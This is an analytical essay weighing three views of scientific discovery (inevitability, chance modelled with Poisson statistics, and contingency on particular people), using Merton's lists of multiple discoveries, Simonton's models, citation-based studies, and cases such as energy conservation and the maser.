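Scientists often know who else is working on their problem, so their fear of being beaten is some evidence that a rival exists. But they would have good reason to hurry even if a rival were unlikely. Publishing a few months early usually does little harm, while coming second can mean losing most of the credit, so a one-in-ten chance of a competitor might be enough to make someone rush. Some discoverers didn't rush at all. Darwin left his theory of natural selection unpublished for most of twenty years, and Gray put the telephone aside because he didn't expect it to make money.

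### Whether any discovery could count against Merton

Merton counts a discovery made independently by two people as a multiple. He can also count a discovery made by only one person, by arguing that its publication stopped others from making it independently. No list of discoverers could then contradict his thesis, so in this form it is unfalsifiable.

To be testable, the inevitability view needs a deadline, since "somebody would have found it eventually" is compatible with a wait of five hundred years. It also needs cases where publication could not have stopped others from making the discovery independently. Neglected work comes close to meeting this second condition. Hardly anyone took in Mendel's results, so the 35 years before their rediscovery are a rough measure of how long biology would have taken without him. Cavendish's unpublished notebooks could provide a fairer test because they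 contain many results. A historian would have to list all the important ones, including any that nobody else had found when the notebooks came to light, and work out what proportion other scientists had reached and how soon. Merton's remark that others rediscovered many of them doesn't give that proportion.

Nuclear research during the Second World War provides another test, because secrecy kept the teams apart. In *Convergence*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) describes the physicist Spencer Weart's comparison of these teams. Six of them, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, independently found the four-factor formula, which physicists use to work out whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. A Japanese team nearly found it.

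Six teams out of seven is impressive, and forestalling can't explain it. The case also met every condition the inevitability view requires. Physicists around the world had read about nuclear fission in 1939, and several governments then put able people to work on it. The formula is therefore good evidence that a discovery comes quickly when its prerequisites are new and the effort is large, though most scientific problems don't get that kind of effort.

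Kelly cites the biographer Walter Isaacson, who thinks that somebody else would have come up with relativity if Einstein hadn't, but not for at least ten years. Kelly concludes that the greatest genius can get ahead of the inevitable "by maybe 10 years", which treats Isaacson's minimum as something like a maximum. Whether a discovery that would otherwise have come ten years later counts as inevitable also depends on the purpose. The delay hardly matters in a history of civilisation, but it is a serious problem for someone who needs the result within five years.

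In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) looked for multiples without relying on historians' lists. They searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently displaced the same earlier reference, meaning that later authors cited the new paper instead of the old one. They found that breakthroughs tend to come as multiples and take this as support for Merton, though the distribution of multiples doesn't fit his statistical model. Their method finds papers that play the same role in the literature, but those papers may not report the same discovery. For instance, two different laboratory techniques could each make an older one obsolete.

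### How many people, and how able

Despite his bolder claims, Merton wrote in 1963 that nobody knows how many scientists must work on a problem, or how competent they must be, to make a solution likely within a given time.

This is why Merton warned funders against eliminating duplication. He agreed that a second team may be a waste on routine problems, which any competent scientist who works on them will solve. For difficult and important problems, he wanted to find the number of teams beyond which another would add little to the chance of success, though he admitted that he had barely formulated this question, let alone answered it. If each team independently has a one-in-four chance of solving a problem in ten years, one team gives a 25 per cent chance of a solution, four give 68 per cent, eight give 90 per cent and sixteen give 99 per cent. The first eight teams are worth having, but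 the next eight add only nine percentage points. In practice nobody knows each team's chance of success, and teams with the same training tend to fail for the same reasons, so extra teams may help less than this example suggests.

Duplication can help even after someone has made a discovery, because two or three independent announcements are harder to miss than one. Mendel's rules spread after three people reported them in 1900, although biologists were also more receptive by then. Independent discovery is also some evidence that a result is true, though Merton noted that scientists have sometimes arrived independently at the same error.

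Merton also found a place for genius, which Kroeber's argument had made almost irrelevant. He thought it a mistake to choose between a theory in which great scientists are responsible for every basic advance and one in which they are dispensable. He called a genius the "functional equivalent" of a considerable number of other people, of varying talent, who together would eventually have made all the same discoveries.

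His evidence was that great scientists were involved in so many multiples. Kelly says the physicist Lord Kelvin was involved in 30. If a different person matched Kelvin each time, it took 30 people to repeat what he had done. This argument works for the discoveries that somebody else also made, but applying it to the rest of Kelvin's work assumes that others would have made those discoveries too, which is the point in dispute. It also treats a genius's work as a collection of separate results. Thirty people who each have one piece of a theory might take a long time to see that the pieces belong together.

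Even if Merton is right, losing a genius could cause a serious delay. The thirty people needed to make the same discoveries may already be working in a crowded field, but not in a field of twelve. There the discoveries would come later, either after more people joined or as the twelve worked through them more slowly.

### Kelly on the order of inventions

Kelly also offers evidence about the order of many steps in technology, which bears more directly on prerequisite chains than simultaneous discoveries do. For most of prehistory, people on different continents had little or no contact, so he treats the continents as separate runs of the same experiment. If technology has a natural order, it should have developed in a similar order on each continent.

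Kelly used the archaeologist John Troeng's catalogue of 53 prehistoric innovations that appeared independently in three regions (Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia and Australia). Twenty-two of them also appeared in the Americas. Working with a statistician, he compared the order in which the innovations appeared in each region and found a correlation of 0.93 for the three regions and 0.85 for all four, where 1 would mean an identical order. He concludes that whenever technology develops, it develops in the same direction.

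The figure is high, but it doesn't require a long chain. Suppose the 53 innovations fell into four eras of equal size, the eras always came in the same order, and the order within each era was random. If Kelly's coefficient is an ordinary rank correlation, it would be about 0.94 for two regions. His result is therefore compatible with a serial depth of only four.

A shared order doesn't establish dependence either. Some steps do depend on earlier ones, since nobody can make textiles without thread. But Kelly also reports that rock art always came before sewing, and he knows of no reason why it should. Perhaps some inventions are easier than others, or people can support more crafts as their settlements grow. Ogburn accepted that people could reach the same invention from different starting points. He noted that pottery may have developed from basketry in Arizona without having done so everywhere.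 Troeng's catalogue also contains only innovations that appeared in at least three regions, so it would exclude the wheel if Ogburn was right that it was invented only once.

Kelly sensibly limits what is inevitable to the general idea of an invention, not its particular form. He infers this from the inventor Danny Hillis, who told him that tens of thousands of people might think of the same possibility, such as using electricity for lighting. Perhaps one in ten of them would see roughly how to do it, one in ten of those would work out the details, and one in ten of those would get a device to work for long. Usually only one person's version catches on. Hillis meant these numbers as a metaphor, not as data. Historians have named 23 people who made incandescent bulbs before Edison, with different filaments, wires and bases. Weart's nuclear teams likewise wrote the four-factor formula in different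 ways, and four of the six treated it as mere theory and made little use of it.

Almost anything looks inevitable if it is described in general enough terms. Kelly argues that stories about boy wizards with owls at magical schools were inevitable in Western culture by the 1990s, because several authors had written something of the kind before *Harry Potter*. Anyone testing the inevitability view has to decide, before looking at the cases, how alike two discoveries must be to count as the same. The details often matter for science that relies on earlier results, because a later researcher may need the working device or the exact theorem rather than the general idea that several people had at the time.

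### Lemley on patents

The lawyer Mark Lemley applied the inevitability view to patent law. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly, which is costly for everyone else. American law justifies this cost by the inventions the public would not otherwise get, and it refuses patents on inventions that would be obvious to ordinary workers in the field. Lemley argues that the lone genius is largely a myth, even for the most celebrated inventions. Edison found a bamboo fibre that worked better in a light bulb that William Sawyer and Albon Man had developed. At least eight people have a claim to the steamboat. Lemley reasons that if several teams were about to produce most important inventions anyway, the patent office, which granted 219,614 patents in 2010, should grant very few.

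Lemley relies partly on Ogburn and Thomas, whose work he reads as showing that inventions with only one inventor are rare, but their list cannot show this because it contains only multiples. He adds that between 90 and 98 per cent of modern patent lawsuits are against people who developed the technology independently. However, patent owners sue only when somebody else is using the invention, so the lawsuits leave out every patented invention that nobody else used. Lemley does accept that true singletons exist and says that they often come from an accident or an experimental error, which makes his version of the view easier to test than Merton's.

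Lemley also suggests that patents could still be useful because inventors who fear losing a patent to a competitor may work faster, which would bring inventions forward. He finds some support for this in the history of major inventions, though he calls it far from uniform. If he is right about these races, inventions don't simply arrive when their prerequisites do, because some of the wait is search time that a strong enough incentive can shorten.

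## The view that repeated discovery is what chance produces among many attempts

Kroeber, Merton and Lemley all took long lists of multiples as a sign that somebody was bound to make each discovery. On the chance view, such a list records coincidences and omits the problems that nobody solved.

### The Poisson model

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each grabbing an apple at random from a tree that holds 1,000. Some people will have an apple to themselves, and others will find another hand already on it. About 368 apples will have no hand on them.

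These numbers come from the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes when there are many attempts and each one is unlikely to succeed. If a possible discovery has m discoverers on average, the probability that it has exactly k is

e^(−m) m^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, with 0! equal to 1. The average m combines the number of people who try with each person's chance of success. A hundred people with one chance in a hundred each give m = 1. The formula assumes that m is the same for every problem, that people work independently, and that nobody stops because somebody else has succeeded.

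With m = 1, the probability of no discoverers is e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, and the probability of exactly one is the same. The probability falls to 18 per cent for two discoverers and 6 per cent for three, which leaves about 2 per cent for four or more.

Out of every 100 possible discoveries in such a world, historians would know of 63, and 26 of those, or about two in five, would be multiples. Multiples would be common, yet nobody would have made the other 37 discoveries, even though all their prerequisites were available.

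For a discovery to be close to inevitable, m has to be much higher. A 99 per cent chance that somebody succeeds requires an m of about 4.6. About 94 per cent of possible discoveries would then be multiples, and triplets (multiples with three discoverers) would outnumber pairs by about three to two. By contrast, of the 264 multiples on Merton's list, 179 have two discoverers, 51 have three and 34 have more.

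The 37 missed discoveries could still be made later. If a second generation made the same effort, it would make about 23 of them and miss 14. The formula doesn't include time, so it can't be used to work out whether a failure lasts ten years or a thousand. The model therefore counts only against versions of the inevitability view that set a deadline.

### Fitting the model to an incomplete list

We can estimate m from the multiples alone, because the formula fixes the ratios between the numbers of pairs, triplets and so on. This is useful because the lists of multiples leave out singletons, and undiscovered cases can't be counted. The number of triplets divided by the number of pairs should equal m/3. In Merton's list that ratio is 51/179, which gives an m of about 0.85. We can then use m to estimate the number of singletons and the number of undiscovered cases, which Simonton calls "nulltons".

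Simonton's *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own papers, reports that in 1978 he fitted the Poisson distribution to Merton's list and to Ogburn and Thomas's. The distribution predicted almost all of the variation in how many multiples had two discoverers, three and so on. He concluded that total failures, or nulltons, are common and that progress is therefore largely indeterminate. In a 1986 paper he put the probability of a nullton at over one third, which corresponds to a mean number of discoverers (m) below about 1.1.

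The good fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because pairs and triplets make up 87 per cent of Merton's list and any curve that starts high and falls steeply will predict most of the variation. The model fits the larger multiples badly. With m = 1, it predicts about 0.6 multiples with six or more discoverers in a list of 264, but Merton's list contains 11.

The estimate of m also depends on which part of the list one uses. The ratio of triplets to pairs gives 0.85, quadruplets to triplets 1.33, and quintuplets to quadruplets 1.76. There are only six quintuplets, so some of the variation is noise. But the differences matter because the implied share of nulltons falls from 43 to 26 to 17 per cent.

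Gaps in the historical record can make the estimate of m too high or too low. Simonton suspected that historians had missed many multiples, especially those with few discoverers. If so, the lists contain too few pairs, and the true m is lower than it appears. Historians may also know of a discovery but not of everyone who made it, which would make the estimate too low. Suppose m is really 2 and historians miss half of all discoverers at random. The surviving record will look the same as if m were 1, with 37 per cent of possible discoveries appearing to be nulltons. Only 14 per cent would be true nulltons, and the rest would be discoveries for which historians missed every discoverer.

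In 1979 Simonton also tested the chance view in other ways, using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. He looked at the distribution of multiples overall and within each discipline, and at whether eminent scientists took part in more multiples and were more often first. The results supported the chance view most and the inevitability view second. Chance gives a simple explanation of Kelvin's 30 or so multiples, which Merton would have taken as a sign that Kelvin was worth many lesser scientists. Someone who tries a great many problems has more chances to coincide with other people.

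### Whether news of a discovery changes the numbers

A defender of the inevitability view can keep a high m and still explain why pairs are so common, by arguing that once two people have announced a discovery, the third and fourth hear about it and stop. The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner argued similarly in 1983. They proposed a "negative contagious" Poisson model, in which each discovery makes further independent discoveries of the same thing less likely, and argued that it fitted the historical lists better than the simple model.

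Simonton replied in 1986 that the simple Poisson is the contagious model with contagion set to zero, and that the contagion estimated from the lists is very close to zero. In a simple Poisson distribution, the variance (a measure of spread) equals the mean. Negative contagion would make the variance smaller than the mean, since few discoveries would get beyond two or three discoverers. Simonton found the two nearly equal, and the small contagion that remained was positive in all three lists he examined, as if one discovery made another slightly more likely. He added that even on Brannigan and Wanner's model, multiples are rarer than either singletons or nulltons.

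This is a good reply to the claim that negative contagion is needed to explain the lists, but it doesn't show that news has no effect. The variance will rise above the mean if some problems attract far more effort than others, and news of a discovery will lower the variance if it makes people stop. The two effects could be large and still nearly cancel out. Simonton also had to estimate the mean and variance without a record of how many cases had no discoverer or only one.

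Simonton uses the communication lag to explain why co-discoverers tend to make their discoveries close together. If word of a first success takes two years to spread, every multiple will look simultaneous, even if the prerequisites had been available for decades. The dates of a multiple may therefore reflect how fast news travelled rather than when the discovery became possible.

### Li, Lin and Wu's long tail

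Price and Simonton had to rely on lists that historians had compiled by hand. Li and colleagues instead used citations and the "disruption index". For any paper, let Nᵢ be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only its references. The index is

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

and ranges from −1 to 1. A paper scores highly when later scientists cite it and no longer cite the work it drew on. Li and colleagues argue that this mostly means displacing its single most-cited reference.

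They selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and counted papers as one multiple if they displaced the same reference. For example, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church count as co-discoverers because their papers both displaced Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on the limits of mathematical proof. They compared the resulting 624 multiples with three other sets: Merton's 264, a list of 1,434 that they credit to Simonton, and 880 from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures.

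In all four sets, far more discoveries had many discoverers than the Poisson model predicts. Li and colleagues still side with Merton on inevitability. Oddly, they attribute the Poisson model they reject to him, although Price suggested it and Simonton used it to argue against inevitability.

The long tail is probably real, since it also appears in the lists that historians compiled by hand. The new set of 624 is weaker evidence, because two papers can displace the same earlier paper without making the same discovery. Edward Lorenz's 1963 paper, which showed that simple equations for a heated fluid can have chaotic solutions, displaced one by Lord Rayleigh on convection currents. If another paper had displaced Rayleigh's by giving a better account of convection, the method would have paired it with Lorenz's, even if it had nothing to do with chaos.

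Li and colleagues defend their method by noting that a highly disruptive paper and its most-cited reference belong to the same field 62 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for papers paired at random. But there are only 292 fields, and one covers all of molecular biology. Scientists also mostly cite work in their own field, so random pairs are too weak a baseline. Finally, the figure compares each paper with the one it displaced, so it doesn't show whether two papers that displaced the same reference made the same discovery.

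A shared reference also does not show that two discoveries were independent. One of the researchers' main examples is the double helix of DNA, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they built their model, and the two papers appeared in the same issue of *Nature*.

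The index can also miss real multiples. In November 1974, teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, and cited each other's papers. Physicists who later cited both teams therefore seemed to be citing a paper together with one of its references, which lowers D. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* shows that the two papers scored −0.11 and −0.64, but would have scored 0.085 and 0.80 without the mutual citations. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on why particles have mass dropped from 0.28 to −0.27 because he cited François Englert and Robert Brout, who had independently reached the same idea. A cut-off of 0.2 would exclude all three papers.

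There are other ways to find multiples from citations. The same study gave each paper two positions on its map of the literature, one based on the earlier work the paper drew on and the other on the later work that drew on it. Pairing papers from the same year whose later influence was most alike produced 18,417 candidate pairs in physics. This method follows citations over several steps, so a single link between two teams makes little difference. In an INSEAD Knowledge article, Michaël Bikard describes finding "paper twins" through the ways scientists share credit, such as placing very similar articles next to each other. He notes that in technology, teams don't share credit this way, so his method suits science better than invention.

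Even if all 624 of Li and colleagues' multiples were genuine, they would have to average about ten papers each to include half of the 12,564 breakthrough papers. Most multiples in the historical lists are pairs. Unless the new set is very different, most of the breakthroughs that Li and colleagues selected were singletons by their own measure.

### How chance can produce a long tail

The simple Poisson model fails partly because it assumes that every problem has the same m. Hundreds of people may work on a famous problem while nobody works on an obscure one, and some problems are much easier than others. If m varies, chance alone will produce a long tail, because crowded and easy problems will have many discoverers.

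Suppose m varies from problem to problem so that low values are common and high values increasingly rare, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution. If the overall average is μ, the probability that a discovery has exactly k discoverers works out as

μ^k / (1 + μ)^(k+1)

With μ = 0.5, discoveries with three discoverers are a third as common as those with two, and the same ratio applies for each additional discoverer. The table compares Merton's list with this model and with two simple Poisson models, one with m = 1 and one with m = 1.4, the value that best fits the whole list.

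| Number of discoverers | Merton's list | Every problem has m = 1 | Every problem has m = 1.4 | m varies, with an average of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 | 156 | 176 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 | 73 | 59 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | 26 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Share of possible discoveries that nobody makes | Unknown | 37% | 25% | 67% |

The model with varying m fits best, though it still predicts too few discoveries with six or more discoverers. Letting effort vary more widely would lengthen the tail. Like Price's, this is a chance model, and it implies that people miss two thirds of what they could find. A long tail is therefore not evidence that discoveries are inevitable.

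The claim that a third of possible discoveries go unmade rests more on the model's assumptions than on the historical evidence. In 1986, Simonton ran six computer simulations of multiple discovery. In some of them, a discovery dropped out of the pool once made, scientists learned of each other's successes and failures, or some problems were easier than others. All six produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of nulltons, the possible discoveries that nobody makes. The historical lists of multiples therefore can't be used to determine which simulation is closest to real science.

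If m varies between problems, some discoveries can still be inevitable. When governments put able physicists to work on nuclear fission, m for the four-factor formula was presumably high, and six teams found it. The inevitability view may be right about problems like that but wrong about the many problems that few people attempt. Problems that many people work on are also the most likely to appear on a list of multiples, so someone who generalises from the list will overestimate how inevitable discoveries usually are.

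### What the chance view concedes

The chance view is consistent with discoveries having prerequisites. Until the prerequisites exist, m is zero, however many people try. After that, m is above zero, but it may be 0.1 or 10. So the prerequisites are necessary but may be far from sufficient.

In *Creativity in Science*, Simonton (2004) tries to combine four explanations of scientific creativity: chance, logic, genius and the zeitgeist, or spirit of the times, which is roughly the inevitability view. He treats chance, in the form of ideas combining unpredictably, as the primary cause, and the other three as influences that help or limit it. Genius then includes skill at exploiting luck. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because a skilled scientist's success and a lucky one's can both count in its favour.

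Some discoveries need very little luck. Over lunch, the psychologist Herbert Simon told eight applied mathematicians that his data fitted an exponential curve for large values and a straight line for small ones, and asked for a smooth function that would fit the whole range. Within minutes, five of them found the formula for the radiation from a hot body that had helped win Max Planck a Nobel Prize. If each person had a five-in-eight chance of finding it, the probability that all eight would fail is about 1 in 2,500.

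Simon had made the problem much easier by telling them which data mattered and how the data behaved at each end. But Planck's own case was similar. In October 1900 a colleague told him about new measurements at long wavelengths, and he had the formula that evening. The last prerequisite was nearly sufficient in this case, at least for someone who had worked on the problem for years.

X-rays are a better example for the chance view. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895, when he noticed a screen glowing across his laboratory. He needed a glass tube that could pass an electric current through a near-vacuum, and physicists had already been using such tubes for about twenty years.

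## The view that discoveries depend on particular people and choices

The physicist Arthur Goodspeed and the photographer William Jennings made an X-ray photograph before Röntgen did. They spent an evening in Philadelphia in February 1890 working with the kind of tube Röntgen later used. When Jennings developed his plates, one had two round shadows on it that neither man could explain, so they put it away. They realised what it was only after reading about Röntgen, who had dropped his other work for about seven weeks to find out what was making a screen near his tube glow.

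On the chance view, Goodspeed and Jennings were unlucky, and enough attempts by anybody would have made up for it. On the contingency view, they already had the luck they needed, and the discovery depended on what they chose to do with the plate, so more attempts by people who would have made the same choice might not have helped.

People who stress contingency make three main arguments. Lists of multiple independent discoveries give one name to discoveries that were really different. Many discoveries came long after they had become possible. And in some cases, nobody else seems to have been close to the same discovery.

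### Whether co-discoverers found the same thing

According to the law of conservation of energy, energy can change form, for instance from motion to heat, but the total never changes. Ogburn and Thomas, whom *Simultaneous Invention* quotes, wrote that Joule, Thomson, Colding and Helmholtz each formulated the law independently in 1847 and that Mayer had anticipated them in 1842. At least one of those names is a mistake, since William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, still thought in 1848 that turning heat into work was probably impossible.

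The philosopher Thomas Kuhn studied the case much more closely in 1959. He named twelve people who had "grasped for themselves essential parts of the concept of energy and its conservation", most of them between 1830 and 1850. Katzir (2019) notes in *Employment Before Formulation* that Kuhn called them "pioneers" instead of discoverers because their ideas differed so much. In *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*, Kipnis (2014) quotes the passage where Kuhn sorted them by what they had announced.

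| Pioneers | Dates | What they announced |
|---|---|---|
| Mayer, Joule, Colding, Helmholtz | 1842–47 | A general principle of conservation, with numerical applications |
| Carnot, Séguin, Holtzmann, Hirn | Before 1832 to 1854 | Heat and work are interchangeable at a fixed rate, with a figure for the rate |
| Mohr, Grove, Faraday, Liebig | 1837–44 | A single "force" takes the form of heat, electricity, motion and so on, and nothing can create or destroy it |

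Even the four men in the top row started from different problems. James Joule, a brewer's son from Manchester, built electric motors and wanted to know how much work they did for the zinc their batteries used. That led him to the relation between work and heat. Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Conservation of Energy*, describe his 1845 experiment, in which he used falling weights to turn a paddle in a container of water and measured how much the water warmed.

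According to Fowler's *The Discovery of Energy Conservation*, the physician Robert Mayer tried at the age of ten to build a water wheel that would pump its own water back up. As a ship's doctor in Java, he noticed that his patients' venous blood was unusually red and began to wonder how the body's heat and work depend on what it burns. Hermann von Helmholtz, who also came to the subject through physiology, gave the principle of energy conservation its mathematical form.

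The Danish engineer Ludvig Colding believed that the forces of nature could not perish because they expressed God's essence. Kragh (2009), in *Conservation and controversy*, quotes an 1856 lecture in which Colding counted thinking among the activities that these forces sustain. Colding concluded that the forces of nature must be continuously declining, since intellectual life was growing. This is hard to reconcile with the law of energy conservation in physics textbooks. Kragh remarks that even in the case of Mayer and Joule, we can recognise only in hindsight that they had discovered the same thing.

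Katzir summarises two historians who reject the label "simultaneous discovery" for energy conservation. Yehuda Elkana argued that a group in England, working on how efficiently one kind of power converts into another, got different results from a mostly German group working on animal heat and the philosophy of nature. Crosbie Smith treats energy conservation as part of a new way of doing physics that Thomson and other northern British scientists promoted, rather than as a discovery about nature, and he considers its spread more important than who formulated it first.

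Kuhn proposed three shared factors to explain why so many people had got so close at once. One was the growing number of known conversion processes, by which one force of nature produces another. Bowler and Morus describe a lecture demonstration by William Grove that linked several of these processes. Light caused a chemical reaction on a photographic plate, the reaction drove a current through a wire, and the current moved a magnetic needle and heated a metal coil. Kuhn's second factor was a concern with engines, and his third was *Naturphilosophie*, a Romantic German philosophy that saw nature as a single living whole.

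These factors have held up poorly. According to Katzir, physicists already knew of many conversion processes in the late eighteenth century, so those processes can't easily explain a rush of discoveries in the 1840s. Closer study found no important contributor with a real connection to *Naturphilosophie*. Engines mattered to Joule and Carnot, but not to Helmholtz or, Kragh adds, to Colding's early work. None of Kuhn's factors applied to all the discoverers he listed.

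*Kuhn Revisited*, a paper for a history of science conference in July 2026, extends the list to twenty pioneers and proposes different causes. By the 1840s many physicists had come to think of heat as the motion of molecules, which let them apply a conservation rule that mechanics had used for decades. The paper also treats Michael Faraday and Justus von Liebig as pivotal. Faraday objected to the theory that a battery produces current merely because two metals touch, since the battery would then do work without using anything up. Liebig published an incoherent argument about the "vital force" in living things, which set both Mayer and Helmholtz thinking.

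The same paper weakens the claim that the discoveries were independent, because nearly all the pioneers had contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work. Kuhn had believed that Mayer, Joule and Colding worked in complete ignorance of one another. But Peter Mark Roget had made much the same objection to the battery theory before Faraday, which also weakens the case that Faraday was indispensable.

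### Why partial overlap may be enough

A defender of the inevitability view can accept most of this. To replace Joule, someone only had to supply the part of his work that later physicists used, and could do so without sharing his religion, his interest in zinc or his idea of what he was doing.

Several pioneers of energy conservation calculated how much work produces a given amount of heat, so we can compare this part of their work. In modern units, Sadi Carnot's unpublished notes imply about 3.6 joules per calorie, Colding got 3.7 in 1847, and Joule's paddle experiment gave about 4.8. The modern figure is about 4.2. The pioneers disagreed about God and the nature of force, but they could hardly have all come this close to the modern figure unless they were measuring the same thing.

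Katzir's own research also suggests that the principle depended less on any particular person. From the late 1810s, scientists in several countries used the rule that power cannot come from nothing to work out new results about light, magnets, batteries and animal heat. They had no clear concept of energy and often defined the conserved quantity vaguely. Scientists had been using this reasoning for nearly thirty years when Helmholtz formalised it in his 1847 memoir.

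But a co-discoverer whose work nobody read would have been a poor substitute for Joule. Carnot's figure was published in 1878, long after his death. Colding's 1843 paper stayed unpublished until 1856 and then appeared only in Danish. Kipnis surveyed 61 scientific works on the subject from 1851 to 1861 and found that 42 cited Joule, 13 cited Mayer and none cited Colding. Kuhn set influence aside because he was asking who could have had the idea, but estimating how long the law would have been delayed without Joule requires taking influence into account.

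Breaking up the label changes what the case is evidence for. A single discovery made by twelve people at once would be a very unusual multiple. Three or four related results with a few discoverers each are much more ordinary, and we would expect them on the chance view if many people were working in the area. Broad labels may explain the size of some of the very large multiples that the Poisson model fails to predict. For example, Ogburn and Thomas counted at least six inventors of the thermometer, but an open tube, whose reading also changes with air pressure, is a different instrument from a sealed one.

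The economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter test of sameness. In *Michał Kalecki and the General Theory* (1989), he argued that a scientist should get credit for a discovery only if it belongs to the "central message" of his work, so that we can tell he really meant it. His example was John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* (1936), which explained how an economy can get stuck with high unemployment because people and firms spend too little. Other economists had claimed that Michał Kalecki in Poland and a group in Stockholm found the theory independently. Patinkin replied in *Anticipations of the General Theory?* that they had mostly worked on different problems, and that what they did write about Keynes's problem was not central to their work.

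Patinkin's test would remove Patrick Matthew from the discoverers of natural selection, since he put the idea mostly in an appendix to a book on another subject. The test seems reasonable for awarding credit, but less suitable for judging whether a discoverer was replaceable. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* describes several German economists who anticipated Keynes's theories and applied them before his book came out, then rejected parts of the book when they read it. They fail the test because their central message differed from his, yet a government that wanted advice on unemployment in 1932 could have got much of it from them.

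So the argument from sameness works better against long lists of simultaneous discoveries than against the claim that individual discoverers are replaceable. Replaceability depends less on how much of a discovery other people had than on whether they had the part that the next person needed, and nobody has checked this for most entries on the lists.

### Discoveries that came long after they were possible

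Even a perfect list of multiples would not explain why inventors often left the prerequisites unused for so long. Schmookler (1962) raised this objection to Ogburn and his followers in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*. He agreed that every new idea builds on earlier ones, but argued that earlier knowledge alone can't explain how long people take to build on it, or why they make only some of the inventions it permits.

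The economist Jacob Schmookler thought that invention depended mainly on what inventors expected to gain. He compared American patents on railway equipment with investment in railways over about a century and found that they rose and fell together. Investment peaked in 1911 and patents in 1912, when motor vehicles were beginning to draw away money and talent. Patents usually changed direction one to three years after investment did, so waves of invention probably didn't cause the investment booms, although the lag was partly due to the time the Patent Office took to grant patents.

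He also compiled chronologies of important inventions in railways, farming, paper making and petroleum refining. Scientific discoveries had no obvious role in triggering these inventions, though many of those in refining and paper making could not have been made until the necessary chemistry was known.

Schmookler's work only partly supports the contingency view. If inventors pursue what is profitable, the state of the market may determine when an invention arrives, but which inventor makes it may still matter very little.

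According to (Roughly) Daily, the writer Brian Potter recently tried to measure the delays by having the AI model Claude estimate when each of 166 major inventions could first have appeared, given the science and technology it needed. He used two dates for each invention, the earliest at which it was "plausible" and the earliest at which it was "straightforward". Of the 166, 107 (64 per cent) appeared within 50 years of the plausible date, and 150 (90 per cent) within 50 years of the straightforward date. Thirty appeared more than a century after they were plausible, and eight appeared more than a thousand years after.

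Potter mainly concluded that most inventions are made soon after they become straightforward, and that the delays have shortened. All 60 of the inventions made after 1900 came within 50 years of becoming straightforward, and three quarters came within ten. Medical inventions had the longest delays and electronic ones the shortest. These findings are closer to the inevitability view than to the contingency view, at least for the twentieth century.

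The estimates are rough, and Potter isn't certain of them. A judge, human or machine, who knows how an invention works can easily think it became straightforward earlier than it did, which makes the delay seem too long. A list of inventions can also make delays seem too short, because it leaves out everything that people could have invented but still haven't. Suppose each possible invention has a 2 per cent chance of being made each year, so that the average wait is 50 years, and the number of new possibilities also grows by 2 per cent a year. Most possibilities are then recent, and so are most of those already invented. The average delay among inventions already made will be 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25 years, which is half the true wait.

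Potter found a few inventions that seem to have been useful and feasible long before anyone thought of them. They include Thomas Blanchard's lathe for copying irregular shapes, James Neilson's idea of preheating the air blown into iron furnaces, and the safety pin. The safety pin is a doubtful example, since Bronze Age people fastened their clothes with brooches that worked in much the same way.

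The maser, a microwave amplifier that was the forerunner of the laser, prompted Potter's study. Einstein described in 1917 how radiation can make an atom or molecule in a high-energy state release its energy as similar radiation. If more molecules are in the high-energy state than in the low one, a condition called population inversion, the radiation grows stronger as it passes through them. Charles Townes of Columbia University worked out in April 1951 how to produce this effect inside a metal cavity like those in radar sets, and he and two younger colleagues had a maser running by 1954. The historian Joan Bromberg, whom Potter cites, writes that the device's predecessors had existed for decades before Townes combined them.

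Townes had designed radar systems during the Second World War, and the American Institute of Physics describes him as applying an engineer's insight to a physicist's atomic systems. Few people in the 1930s knew both engineering and physics, so the discovery seems to have depended on the right person coming along.

But Townes shared the 1964 Nobel Prize with Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov, as Columbia News' *What Would Cats Chase If Not For This?* mentions, and the two Russians had developed the maser idea independently in Moscow. If the maser could have been invented at any time since the 1920s or 1930s, it would be odd for groups in New York and Moscow to reach it within a few years of each other. More likely something had changed by about 1950. Wartime radar had produced good microwave equipment and many physicists who could use it, which would have made the right sort of person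 common.

A timeline from the American Institute of Physics lists another candidate, Edward Purcell and Robert Pound's 1950 demonstration of a population inversion in a crystal, a year before Townes had his idea. Their experiment may have made the maser easier to imagine, but it can't have been strictly necessary, because Townes got his inversion differently, by using an electric field to separate high-energy ammonia molecules from the rest.

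### Hidden prerequisites and missing markets

The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* generalises this kind of reply. The wait for an invention should be counted only from when it is both technically possible and worth paying for, and technical possibility includes having materials and manufacturing good enough to make it practical. Two-wheeled vehicles were possible in antiquity, but a useful bicycle needs precisely made gears, chains and bearings. A distant ship could read signal flags only with a telescope, so the wait for navies to send messages with flags, which ended in the late 1700s, began only when ships started to carry telescopes.

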